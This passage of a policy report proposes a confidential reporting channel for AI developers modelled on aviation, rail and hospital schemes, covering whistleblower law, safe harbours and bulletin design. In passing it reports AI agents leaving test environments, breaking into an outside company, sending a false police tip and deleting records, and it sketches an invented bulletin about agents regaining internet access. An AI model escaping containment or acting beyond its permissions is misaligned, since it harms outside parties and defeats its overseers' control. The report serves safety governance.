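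In 2010, controllers filed about five times as many reports through a programme agreed with their employer as they had sent directly to ASRS in 2006. Better protection at work is a plausible reason, but a convenient form and encouragement from the union could also account for much of the increase. Still, the figures show that people will report to a programme that involves their employer if they trust the terms.

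### What people at AI developers stand to lose

A waiver of regulatory penalties would not help most people at an AI developer, because they hold no licence and existing AI laws mostly penalise companies. They worry instead about their jobs, their shares and being sued.

Most American employers can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Dismissal is worse for a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa, who generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change immigration status or leave the country.

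Shares can matter more than salary. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year and has a $2 million share grant, which she receives in equal monthly parts over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she loses the remaining 30 of 48 parts, or $1.25 million. A 60-day suspension would cost a pilot on the same salary about $33,000.

Companies may also have some control over shares that employees have already earned. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would stop using the clause, and it released former employees from the promise unless both sides had made it. Even if a company never carries out such a threat, employees who have read the contract have good reason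 to keep quiet.

The third worry is a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company might well lose against an engineer who had reported a real hazard and revealed no secrets. But the case could take years, and the engineer would have to pay a lawyer from the start.

### Laws against retaliation

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose serious dangers, and from making contracts that prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

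The law covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must also report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem.

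The engineer who forgot to turn her monitor back on would probably not be protected, because the danger was not serious enough. Her job would also disqualify her if she worked on computing systems and had no safety duties. She would also be unprotected if a charity ran the channel, because the charity is not on the list of recipients. NASA or NIST would probably count as a federal authority, which is a further argument for a government host. Reports to a charity could qualify if it received them on an agency's behalf, as NASA's contractor does for ASRS, but the charity would then come under the agency's public-records rules. Otherwise the legislature would have to add the channel to the list.

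The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also cover reports of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. A whistleblower who won a case could get their job back with double the lost pay, and these rights could not be waived in an employment contract.

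The bill had apparently not become law by October 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As drafted, it protects reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, so protecting reports to a private channel would again require an amendment.

Even a perfect law against retaliation would protect the engineer only for reporting, not for the mistake she reports. If she admits that she left the monitor off, the company could not legally dismiss her for telling someone, but it might still be able to dismiss her for leaving it off. Whistleblower laws are designed for people who report others, while ASRS and ASAP exist largely for people who report their own mistakes.

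Secrecy can also make a retaliation claim harder to win. An employee who sues has to show that the company knew or suspected that she had reported. If the channel has deleted her name, it cannot confirm that she reported, so she would need the receipt that only she holds. The receipt should show the report's date and general subject, which could help her prove that her troubles at work began afterwards.

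### Promises in contracts

Developers could close much of this gap without waiting for legislation. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A confidential reporting channel could serve as that organisation.

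A useful promise would need to be in the employment contract, because a company can easily withdraw a statement on its website. It might read: "The company will not dismiss, demote, sue or withhold shares from anyone because of a good-faith report to the channel, or because of an honest mistake described in it." It should also cover contractors and people who have left. The protection for honest mistakes matters most, because it would apply even if the company already had the logs.

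The company would still need a way to deal with a person who repeatedly made the same mistake. ASAP uses retraining, and its committee can exclude a report if the person repeats an error the committee has already addressed. A contract could do the same, as long as someone other than the engineer's manager decided what counted as a repeat.

The weakness is that the employee has to enforce the promise against a much richer company, which may say it dismissed her for poor performance. A legal fund paid for by all the developers that use the channel would help. So would a public list of the companies that have signed the standard wording, since job applicants could see which ones had refused.

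### Could AI developers have an ASAP?

A three-party agreement would go further, because people from outside the company would help decide how to treat a report. Developers without unions could still make such an agreement. Under the FAA's terms, the representative can come from "the employee group or employee labor association", so a developer's staff could elect someone. An elected engineer would still be less protected and less well supported than a union official, who has access to the union's lawyers and often cannot be fired over a disagreement.

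The FAA's seat would be harder to fill. Its inspector breaks deadlocks and can drop an enforcement case, and no American agency has a comparable power over an AI engineer or her employer. A retired judge or an analyst from the reporting channel could break deadlocks but would have no penalty to waive. The agreement would therefore be a contract about how the company treats its staff, with a neutral person to interpret it.

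ASAP also gives the employer the report. Its rules allow for versions with the reporter's name removed, but at a developer where only a few hundred people could have written the report, a manager on the committee could often guess who did. An AI agreement should therefore let reporters use the outside channel without telling the committee. It should also require a company to give a year's notice before leaving, and keep protecting everyone who reported before the company left.

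| Measure | Dismissal | Loss of shares | Lawsuit over confidential information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of regulatory penalties | No help | No help | No help | There are hardly any penalties on individuals to waive |
| SB 53 | Helps covered employees who report grave dangers | Helps if the loss is retaliation | Helps if the disclosure went to someone on the list | Does not excuse the reporter's own mistake |
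| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Would help more people, with double back pay | Would probably help if the loss is retaliation | Would help for reports to listed recipients | Still a bill, and does not excuse the reporter's own mistake |
| Promise in the employment contract | Helps, and can cover honest mistakes | Helps if the contract says so | Helps if the contract says so | The employee has to enforce it |
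| Three-party agreement | Helps, with a neutral person to settle disputes | Helps if the agreement covers it | Helps if the agreement covers it | Shows reports to the employer, and needs an employee representative |
| Safe harbour for companies | Indirect help at most | Indirect help at most | Indirect help at most | Protects the company and not the reporter |

The contract promise should come first, since a company could adopt it within weeks and it covers the person who admits an error. A federal ban on retaliation would then give the promise some force if a company broke it. A three-party agreement could wait until a developer's staff had chosen someone they trusted to represent them.

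### Should companies get a safe harbour?

Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet, and some proposals would protect them directly. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbour arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* earlier suggested that regulation could shield developers from legal liability arising from their part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it proposed a kind of bond that each developer would pay up front and get back in stages for taking part in good faith.

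Some evidence suggests that legal duties alone do not get every incident reported. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. It wants regulators to interpret the duty more broadly and to give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

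Critics object that a safe harbour could excuse negligence. A developer that skimped on containment could avoid the consequences by filing a prompt report, even though a careful competitor had paid to do it properly. Other rules may also work mainly because of the threat of liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal framework in which the government's evaluators could not block a release, and treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop.

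A safe harbour could also take evidence away from victims. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, that company will want to know whether the developer had seen the same fault before. A rule that kept everything in a safety report out of court would let the developer protect an embarrassing fact by reporting it.

Immunity is also politically difficult. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's article, thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer it to AI companies after weeks of disclosures about escaped agents. He asked what SAFE, an industry plan for sharing AI security findings, could offer instead. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record.

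Aviation's protections partly answer the critics by excluding the cases that worry them most. ASRS gives no protection for accidents or crimes, and the waiver does not cover reckless conduct. Section 91.25 limits only what the FAA may do, so an injured passenger can still sue an airline. Aviation also has an arrangement for companies that is much closer to what GovAI proposes. The FAA generally forgoes enforcement when an airline finds and discloses its own violation, but only if the airline also promptly fixes the cause.

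Similar exclusions would work fairly well for deciding which of the AI incidents of 2026 merit protection. OpenAI would get no safe harbour for the break-in at Hugging Face, because it harmed an outside company. Anthropic might get one for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which misled nobody, if the company had reported the tip promptly after discovering it and corrected the fault. An agent that got past one barrier and stopped at the next would be the ideal case for protection.

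Aviation is a weaker model for handling recklessness. The FAA has inspectors to investigate a pilot's conduct, and the pilot can take the case to a judge, the NTSB and the courts. No comparable body decides whether an AI developer was reckless, and a company is unlikely to admit recklessness in its own report.

AI incidents are also harder for outsiders to see. Flores pointed out that controllers can watch aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. An airline cannot hide a crash, so it loses little when aviation's protections exclude accidents. An AI developer may be the only one who knows that its agent damaged somebody else's system. If it gets protection for near misses but not for harm, it has the least reason to disclose the worst cases. Those cases need a legal duty to report, with a penalty for silence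 that exceeds what the company would likely lose by reporting. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

For the same reason, a waiver of fines would not tempt these companies much. They would want protection from lawsuits, which is what the victims' objection is about. A two-year trial could offer a reasonable compromise. It could bar regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company, as section 91.25 does for pilots, and waive fines for any minor breach that the company had fixed by an agreed date. It should still allow private lawsuits and let courts obtain the company's own logs. The trial might not attract many reports, but lawmakers could use the results to decide whether a more generous offer justified the harm to victims.

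The regulator would also need a way to find out whether a company had reported honestly. The company's own employees would be the most likely to know, so lawmakers should make sure employees can safely contradict their employer before offering it a safe harbour.

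## Turning reports into warnings and shared lessons

People who take the risk of reporting a hazard hope that someone will fix it, or at least that others will avoid it. Neither ASRS nor CHIRP can fix hazards itself, so both depend on getting the right information to people who can.

### What ASRS sends out

ASRS puts its most urgent warnings into alert bulletins. Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* describes a report of a hole in an engine valve. The reporter suspected a manufacturing fault and feared that other aircraft had similar valves. ASRS sent an alert bulletin to the engine's maker, Lycoming, and to several FAA offices.

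Less urgent hazards go into "For Your Information" notices. ASRS issued 105 notices and 59 bulletins from January 2015 to June 2016, according to NASA slides from 2016. ASRS staff also choose some bulletins and notices to discuss in depth on a monthly call with the FAA and others.

Sometimes a government agency needs to know quickly what pilots have reported about a subject, such as drones or flights with similar call signs. ASRS staff then search the reports and write an analysis, usually within two to ten business days. They had done this only 145 times by the end of 2023, according to NASA.

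People had run over 420,000 searches of the public database by April 2026. Staff also prepare sets of 50 reports on popular subjects. Most reports never reach the database, partly because of limited money. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes ASRS staff as saying that they cannot afford to select more with flat funding.

Focused studies take much longer. ASRS has studied wake turbulence encounters since 2007, recording details such as aircraft spacing and runway layout. It had published 64 studies and special papers by the end of 2023.

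The newsletter, CALLBACK, is the least urgent product and the most widely read, with over 1.5 million reads a year. In one story, a pilot became so disoriented that they briefly thought a working attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, was faulty. The aircraft was descending at over 190 mph before the pilot recovered. Other pilots could learn from the incident even though no airport or manufacturer could have fixed the problem.

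By the end of 2023, ASRS had issued 7,436 alert messages from 2,068,784 reports, or one for every 278.

### The painted X at Los Angeles

An alert that ASRS issued in 2023 about markings at Los Angeles airport shows how the process works when things go well. A pilot reported that a concrete area beside Runway 25L looked like a taxiway but did not connect to anything else. A crew could turn onto it and leave the runway by mistake. ASRS notified the airport manager on 19 January.

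The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel system and could not be removed. It said the concrete was already green with a yellow X, had no painted lines leading to it from the runway, and met the standards. But it accepted that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather, and agreed to repaint, enlarge and move the X.

An inspector with a checklist would presumably have passed the area, so it took a pilot's report to reveal the problem. The airport's reply is only a promise, though, and ASRS does not check whether the airport keeps it.

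### How CHIRP pursues a case

CHIRP's *Air Transport Edition ATFB 157* (2026) prints each report with a comment from CHIRP, based on its advisory boards' discussions, and often with a reply from the airline or the CAA.

In one case, a pilot at a major British airline described a roster of ten trips with only two days off between them. The pilot had already emailed the airline and filed an internal safety report. CHIRP had received several similar reports from the airline's flight crew and raised them with the airline. The airline replied that it had increased the days off after certain trips, and CHIRP judged that this dealt with the reporters' main concerns. CHIRP probably deserves only part of the credit, because the airline was already reviewing its rosters and had fatigue reports from its own staff.

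CHIRP had less success with the pilot's report about an overheated cabin. It took the matter to the CAA, whose medical department replied that no law sets a maximum cabin temperature. The newsletter mentions no plan to introduce one.

Printing the replies lets readers judge them against their own experience. When a pilot complained that a porridge pot and a croissant were too little food for a duty of nine and a half hours, the CAA answered that pilots were at greater medical risk from overeating.

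CHIRP received 477 aviation reports in the year to March 2025 and took up 69 of them, about one in seven, with companies or regulators, according to its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). An AI reporting channel that received 300 reports a year would issue about one warning at ASRS's rate, but would take up more than 40 cases at CHIRP's rate. CHIRP's rate is the better guide, because most ASRS reports are copies of ones that an airline already has.

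CHIRP's *CCFB Edition 70* (2019), a cabin crew newsletter, explains that some reports are never published because staff cannot disguise them well enough without losing the meaning. AI reports would probably have this problem more often.

### How often recipients act

From 2006 to 2015, ASRS issued 2,212 alert messages and received 939 responses, a rate of 42 per cent. NASA's 2016 slides sort the responses by what the recipients said.

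| Response | Share of the 939 responses |
|---|---|
| Acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Began to act because of the alert, but had not finished | 11% |
| Had begun to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Still investigating | 5% |
| Agreed with the facts, but saw no problem or could not solve it | 10% |
| Disputed the facts | 22% |
| Had too little information to act | 12% |
| Had no jurisdiction, or ASRS had expected no response | 4% |

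The first two rows total about 300 responses. If each response concerned a different alert, ASRS knows that about one alert in seven prompted some action. The true share could be higher, since recipients may fix a problem without replying to ASRS. The annual response rate ranged from 24 to 49 per cent between 1999 and 2015, judging by these slides and an older NASA table. NASA's briefing for 2023 gives examples of successful alerts but no overall rate.

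About a third of the responses disputed the facts or asked for more information. This could be a bigger problem for an AI channel, because its analysts would have to remove even more detail from reports than ASRS does. Manufacturers also seem to respond less often than other recipients, which is a concern because AI developers resemble manufacturers more than they resemble airports. In eight of the ten years from 2006 to 2015, the response rate was higher when NASA excluded manufacturers from the calculation.

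### Why a rise in reports is hard to interpret

ASRS reports are not a statistically valid sample, because people choose whether to report and their reasons change. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, warns that people often treat the reports as if they were.

NASA expected its 2023 intake to be 52 per cent above the 2020 level and called the surge a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But part of that rise reflects the return of flights after the pandemic. At CHIRP, reports from commercial flight crew fell from 98 to 52 in a year, and its trustees said they would investigate whether to be "concerned or reassured". In *CHIRP Aviation Annual Report FY2023-24*, Forward thinks that worries about staffing during and after the pandemic had probably inflated the earlier total, for 2022–23.

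Suppose an AI reporting channel receives 10 reports of AI agents leaving their test environments in its first year and 30 in its second. The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose 100 events happened in the first year and people reported 10 per cent of them. At least four combinations of event numbers and reporting rates could produce the 30 reports in the second year.

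| What changed | Events in the second year | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hazards | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| More willingness to report | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| More publicity, which prompts people to report 20 older events | 100 | 10% | 10 new and 20 old |
| Fewer hazards, but much more willingness to report | 50 | 60% | 30 |

In the last row, the hazard has halved while reports of it have tripled. Analysts cannot distinguish these cases by the number of reports alone. Asking when each event happened would reveal which events are old. To distinguish the other cases, analysts would need a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the developers' automatic records of blocked and unblocked connections.

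The reports are still good evidence that a hazard exists and of how it arises. If analysts have merged duplicates and the reports are accurate, 30 reports mean at least 30 events. But the channel should not publish totals for each developer, because journalists would rank the companies, and the one whose staff felt safest reporting might rank worst. Its managers would then have a reason to discourage reports.

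### A model bulletin

The following report is invented. An engineer writes that hardware failed on the Saturday of a holiday weekend while her company was training a model, which she names. She restarted the run from a saved copy. The scheduling software loaded a settings file from March, before the security team blocked internet connections. The company's checks covered new runs but not restarted ones. The AI agents in the run could reach outside websites for 9 hours and 40 minutes, until a colleague noticed 312 downloads from a public software library. She knows of no harm to anyone.

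An analyst could turn this into a bulletin for all developers:

> **Safety alert: restarted training runs may lose their network restrictions.** An engineer at an AI developer restarted a training run after a hardware failure. The restart loaded an old settings file that did not block internet connections, so AI agents in the run could reach outside websites for several hours, until a colleague noticed unexpected downloads. The reporter knows of no harm. The company checked network restrictions on new runs but not on restarted ones. Any developer that keeps these restrictions in a run's own settings could have the same problem. We suggest restarting a small test run from an old saved copy to see whether it can reach a harmless outside address that you control. We also suggest considering blocking connections at the network itself, so that a restart cannot unblock them. This alert is based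 on one report, which our analysts have not verified. Please tell us within 30 days what you found, even if you found nothing.

| Detail in the report | What the analyst did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Removed it | It identifies the company at once |
| The holiday Saturday | Removed it | Few people were on call |
| A restart after a hardware failure | Kept it | It is part of the cause, and hardware fails at every developer |
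| Checks that covered only new runs | Kept it | This is the mistake that others can correct |
| The settings file from March | Changed it to "old" | The month could help the company find the run |
| 9 hours and 40 minutes | Changed it to "several hours" | The exact time would match the company's logs |
| 312 downloads from a named library | Changed it to "unexpected downloads" | The number and name would also match the logs |
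| The scheduling software | Removed it, but told the maker if it is a commercial product | The maker may be able to fix the fault for every customer |

Once the engineer has approved the wording, the channel can send the bulletin based on her report alone, because the bulletin does not need the kind of detail that would justify waiting for three developers.

### When only one company can act

Now suppose the engineer's run is still going, the agents can still reach the internet, and her managers have ignored her. A general bulletin would help other developers, but only her own company can close the connection.

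As at CHIRP, staff should approach the company only with the engineer's consent. They should send the warning to a senior safety officer whom the company has named in advance and who does not manage the team. The company should also have promised in writing not to look for the source. If the engineer refuses because so few people know about the problem that she could be identified, the channel could send a general warning to all the developers, including hers, on the same day. Her company might then check its own runs, or it might not realise that the warning applies to it.

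Two FAA offices receive every ASRS alert, which gives the other recipients a mild incentive to take the alerts seriously. An AI reporting channel could tell its partner agency that it had sent a developer an urgent warning and what it was about, without naming the company.

The operator should agree with the developers beforehand on what happens if a company does nothing. One possible timetable would be:

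- The safety officer confirms receipt within one working day and explains within a week what the company has done.
- If the officer does not reply, the operator contacts a member of the company's board.
- If the hazard remains after two weeks, the operator takes it to a public authority and names the company, provided that the reporter agrees.

If people could be badly hurt within hours, the operator should take all of these steps on the first day. If it would ever override a refusal of consent in order to save lives, it should warn reporters of this before they file.

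Even then, the authority may have no power to stop a training run. The reporter could still go to a regulator as a whistleblower, but she needs to know that the company has not acted, so the channel should post that fact under her reference number.

The channel should publish how many warnings companies leave unanswered each year, without naming the companies. Naming a company might get the hazard fixed, but it would give the company a strong reason to hunt for the reporter, and other developers might stop answering warnings. Withholding names would protect some companies that don't deserve it. ASRS accepts a similar drawback when it leaves enforcement to others.

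### Details that would help an attacker

Bulletins about AI weaknesses could help people cause harm in a way that a bulletin about a confusing taxiway does not. If a bulletin described a wording that makes a model ignore its safeguards, readers could use it the same day. An account of a weakness in how model weights are stored could help a thief.

Before publishing such a lesson, an analyst should ask whether a developer needs the dangerous detail to check its own systems. Often it doesn't. The bulletin about restarted runs, for example, describes a mistake and a test for it but gives no address or password that an intruder could use. When developers do need the detail, the public version could describe only the type of weakness, and named security staff at each developer could receive the rest through a protected system. The most dangerous material, such as help with a pathogen, should go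 only to the secure government office that the channel has arranged to use.

Secrecy should normally have an end date. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, because without a deadline the maker might never fix it. SAFE, the industry's plan for sharing AI security findings, also has publication deadlines. An AI reporting channel could start with 90 days and allow extensions when a company shows it is working on a fix.

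This approach fails for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot force them to install a corrected version, so the flaw may be as useful to an attacker after 90 days as it was on the first day. For these models, the channel should publish defenses for users but withhold the attack method while the model is widely used.

Models may also learn from published bulletins, because developers train them partly on text from the public web. A detailed account of how an agent escaped notice could end up in the training data. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, but a bulletin can easily leave out step-by-step descriptions that readers don't need.

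### Does competition law prevent sharing?

Competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging plans or prices can be evidence of such an agreement. A developer's lawyers may therefore be nervous about any regular exchange with competitors. But a warning that restarted runs can lose their network restrictions would be hard to use for fixing prices. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Their statement did not cover every kind of AI hazard, but the reasoning fits most of them.

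An independent channel reduces the risk further, because employees report to its analysts and the companies don't have to talk to one another. The analysts should delete release dates, prices, customers' names and plans for future products before sharing anything with a rival.

Companies need to be more careful about how they respond to a warning. A company that reads a bulletin and decides on its own to delay a model has made no agreement with its competitors, but five competitors that agree on a call to delay their models may be limiting what customers can buy, even if they mean well. An AI version of ASRS's monthly call should therefore have a fixed agenda, a lawyer present and no discussion of launch dates. Before opening, the operator could also use an existing Justice Department procedure to describe its plans and ask whether the department would object. It would need separate advice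 for Europe and other places where the developers compete.

Trade secrets will probably be a greater obstacle than competition law, because a company can obey the law and still not want to share anything with its rivals.

### Publishing, restricting and staying silent

| Type of lesson | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| A common mistake with a safe check, such as the lost network restrictions | Everyone, through an open bulletin |
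| A hazard that only one company can fix | That company first, then everyone in general terms once it is fixed |
| A weakness that attackers could use and several developers may share | Named security staff at the developers, with a date for deciding on publication |
| A story that would identify the reporter however the analyst edits it | Nobody outside the channel, unless the reporter agrees |
| A method of causing mass harm | The secure government office, without the reporter's name |
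| A claim too vague for anyone to check | Nobody yet, though analysts keep its category in case similar reports arrive |

Open publication should be the default, since hospitals, banks and small developers may run the same kinds of agents and would not be on any restricted list. An analyst who wants to restrict a lesson should have to record the reason, and a second analyst should review the restriction every six months.

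Silence is hardest on reporters, who may conclude that nobody read what they wrote. When a report can't be published, the channel should post a short explanation under the reporter's reference number, such as "We could not publish this without identifying you". Some reporters will then agree to delay publication until they have changed jobs, or suggest a wording the analysts had not considered.

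## Learning from copies in rail and health care

Aviation already had licences, unions and a strong regulator when ASRS began, so its experience cannot show whether a confidential channel would work without them. Railways and hospitals have copied the idea, with mixed results. NASA ran two of the copies, one for American railroads and one for the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A Scottish university started the third, for British railways.

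### How an American railroad joins

Train crews and other railroad workers use the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) to report events that could have turned out worse. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, pays NASA to receive the reports. According to the FRA's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2008), the accident rate fell markedly until 1985 and then levelled off. The regulator thought better technology alone would not lower it much further.

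Railroads were an unpromising place to ask for candour. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1908 law under which injured railroad workers get compensation only if they prove the company was negligent. The amount depends on how the blame is divided, so each side gains by blaming the other.

Before a railroad's workers can use C3RS, the company, its unions and the regulator have to sign an agreement. It specifies which events qualify, the deadline for reporting, whether one crew member's report protects the others, and how to settle disputes. Negotiators took two years to write the model agreement.

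The agreement protects workers from their employer as well as from the regulator. Federal rules normally require a railroad to withdraw a train driver's certificate after certain violations, so the regulator gives each participating railroad a waiver. The protection can even cover mistakes that managers would discover anyway, if the worker tells a manager promptly and also reports to NASA.

C3RS also differs from ASRS in that NASA sends each report, with identities removed, to the reporter's own railroad. There, a peer review team of managers, union members and a federal inspector looks for causes and proposes fixes. C3RS therefore combines ASRS's independent recipient with a joint committee like those in aviation's ASAP.

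Few railroads have joined. In August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 took part (GAO, *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System*, 2022). By December 2024, 25 did (Multer, Safar and colleagues, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, 2024). All the largest freight railroads promised in March 2023 to join, but more than three years later the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) described one of them as still running a trial at three terminals.

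### What happened at the first four railroads

Ranney and colleagues followed the first four sites for five years each. Two belonged to freight railroads (Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific) and two to passenger railroads (New Jersey Transit and Amtrak). The evaluators interviewed people, surveyed workers' attitudes and examined company accident records. The railroads had asked for confidentiality, so the evaluators identified the sites only by number in the results.

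| Site | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error fell by 41%, from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved | Another site at the same railroad showed no significant change |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches were 30% lower, and injuries 18% lower, while people were using the system actively | No other site, only earlier years and periods of low use |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard fell by 20%, just short of statistical significance, and discipline hearings fell by 39% | No other site, only earlier years |
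| 4 | Derailments fell by 32% | They fell by 40% in an area of the same railroad without C3RS |

Site 1 provides the strongest evidence, but it started with more than twice the derailment rate of its comparison site. Unusually high rates often fall back towards the average, so some of the decline might have happened without C3RS. The evaluators also chose to count derailments there partly because people at the site had told them derailments were decreasing, which made a good result more likely. The drop in discipline hearings at Site 3 is partly automatic, since C3RS exists to spare reporters from discipline.

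The explanation for Site 2's results is more persuasive than the statistics. A train damages a switch if it runs through while the switch is set for the other track. Crews used to try to repair the switch themselves to avoid punishment, and a later train sometimes derailed on a bad repair. Under C3RS they could tell a supervisor, who had the switch repaired properly. When reports of damaged switches stopped coming in, derailments returned to roughly their old rate.

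Much of this benefit came from the promise not to punish rather than from NASA's analysis. An AI engineer who discovers she has left a monitor off is in a similar position to the train crew. Her company needs to know within minutes, and she will be much more willing to report it if she knows the company won't fire her.

Site 4 produced more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site but got the least benefit from them. Many reporters seemed more interested in avoiding discipline than in explaining what had happened. The union did not help carry out the fixes, and managers disciplined one man over an offence related to his report, so he lost six months' work. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 per cent at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 per cent at Sites 1 and 2.

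Both passenger railroads stayed in C3RS after their trials, but both freight railroads left because the parties could not agree on how it should continue. One of the freight railroads left even though it had seen improvements.

### What the later evaluations found

Multer and colleagues had access to a comparison of accident rates at railroads that did and did not participate in C3RS. Participating railroads did better in some cases but not consistently, and the comparison could not separate the effect of C3RS from that of other safety measures.

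They also classified 232 fixes that railroads had made in response to reports. About 44 per cent changed procedures, training or supervision, and another 27 per cent were things like signs and notices. Only 16 per cent changed equipment or the design of a process. People can overlook a notice, and many of the fixes were of this kind, so there is reason not to count every fix as a hazard removed. All but one of the railroads in the study tracked their fixes only informally, if at all.

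Confidentiality made the system slow. NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass on an ordinary report, including a compulsory 30-day hold to make it harder for the railroad to guess who had sent it. An urgent warning could take five days. When NASA called reporters for more detail, it reached only 50 to 60 per cent of them, and some probably ignored the call because it came from an unknown number. An AI channel could avoid that problem by letting people book a call when they file a report.

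Two groups of railroad workers resemble people at AI developers more closely than pilots do. The first is workers at very small railroads, where managers can often identify a reporter from the time of day or the type of job. The regulator responded with a trial in which outsiders who know railroads make up the peer review team. The second is dispatchers, who direct train movements. All their actions are recorded, so management can find out about every mistake. The regulator planned another trial to see whether C3RS could work for them. AI developers' systems keep similar records of their engineers' work, so the results could be useful to anyone designing an AI channel.

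The trial at the large freight railroad was meant to last a year. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, evaluators heard during the first nine months that workers doubted both the confidentiality and the protection from discipline. The company had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year, so workers had some reason to expect it to drop this one too.

Each of the three terminals had its own peer review team. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended the change for them. The warning did not reach the rest of the company, so it spread even less than United's warning about the approach to Dulles, which never got beyond the airline.

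### CIRAS and the companies that pay for it

British railways developed their Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS) separately from NASA. According to CIRAS's own history, the train operator ScotRail commissioned a report after an accident at Greenock in 1994, and the report showed that many incidents involved human error. ScotRail then paid the University of Strathclyde to study the problem, and the university developed CIRAS in 1996. Olga Wojtas, a journalist who covered the project, wrote that staff had been reluctant to report because railways linked reporting to discipline.

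The researchers kept the reports on a computer with no network connection, and every night they removed the data and locked it in a safe, Times Higher Education reported. Only two researchers knew the code for place names, because a location on a quiet route could identify the driver. ScotRail's managers received the findings in a form that made disciplinary action impossible. The rail unions and the safety regulator backed the pilot.

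After the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people in London in 1999, the government pressed for a national confidential reporting scheme. A charitable trust took custody of the data, according to *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System*, an account of the scheme published by the US rail regulator. CIRAS now belongs to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body. The scheme's members, including train companies, track contractors and London bus operators, fund it.

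CIRAS staff talk to the reporter, send the company a version of the report without identifying details, and pass the company's answer back to the reporter. They cannot demand an answer as a regulator could. Their leverage comes mainly from membership, since a company that has paid to join can hardly claim that the questions don't concern it. In the scheme's earlier years, every employee covered by it also received a journal with the reports and the actions that followed, so staff could see whether their employer had acted.

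Strathclyde later had to document the effects of its research for the REF, a national assessment of British universities. According to its submission, *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting and analysis system*, the project's leader, John Davies, won 13 grants worth £1.75 million between 1996 and 2001 to study human error and develop CIRAS. One came from another train operator, Great North Eastern Railways, which wanted to enrol its own safety-critical staff. The university credited the work with improving railway safety, but it had an interest in showing success.

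CIRAS also shows that an industry body can be a suitable host for individuals' reports. Companies pay for the service, but separate staff hold the reporters' names. An AI version with only five members would be riskier, because each would supply a fifth of the budget and could seriously damage the service by leaving.

### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

In May 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest hospital network in the United States, agreed with NASA to create the Patient Safety Reporting System. Hospital staff could voluntarily report errors and close calls to NASA, which would remove identifying details and share the lessons, much as it did in ASRS.

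The department had also recently built an internal reporting system. Staff reported problems to their hospital's patient safety manager, and a local team investigated the causes of serious ones. The department promised not to use these investigations for discipline, except in cases such as crimes and deliberately unsafe acts. A local team could read the patient's records, interview everyone involved and change a procedure in its own hospital, none of which NASA's analysts could do.

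The internal system appears to have received far more reports than NASA's. NASA's system has since closed, and NASA's 2025 filing lists reporting forms only for aviation and rail. The reasons for the closure are not well documented, but duplication is a likely one. Once the department had an internal system that people were willing to use, it had less reason to pay for a second one that had less information about each case.

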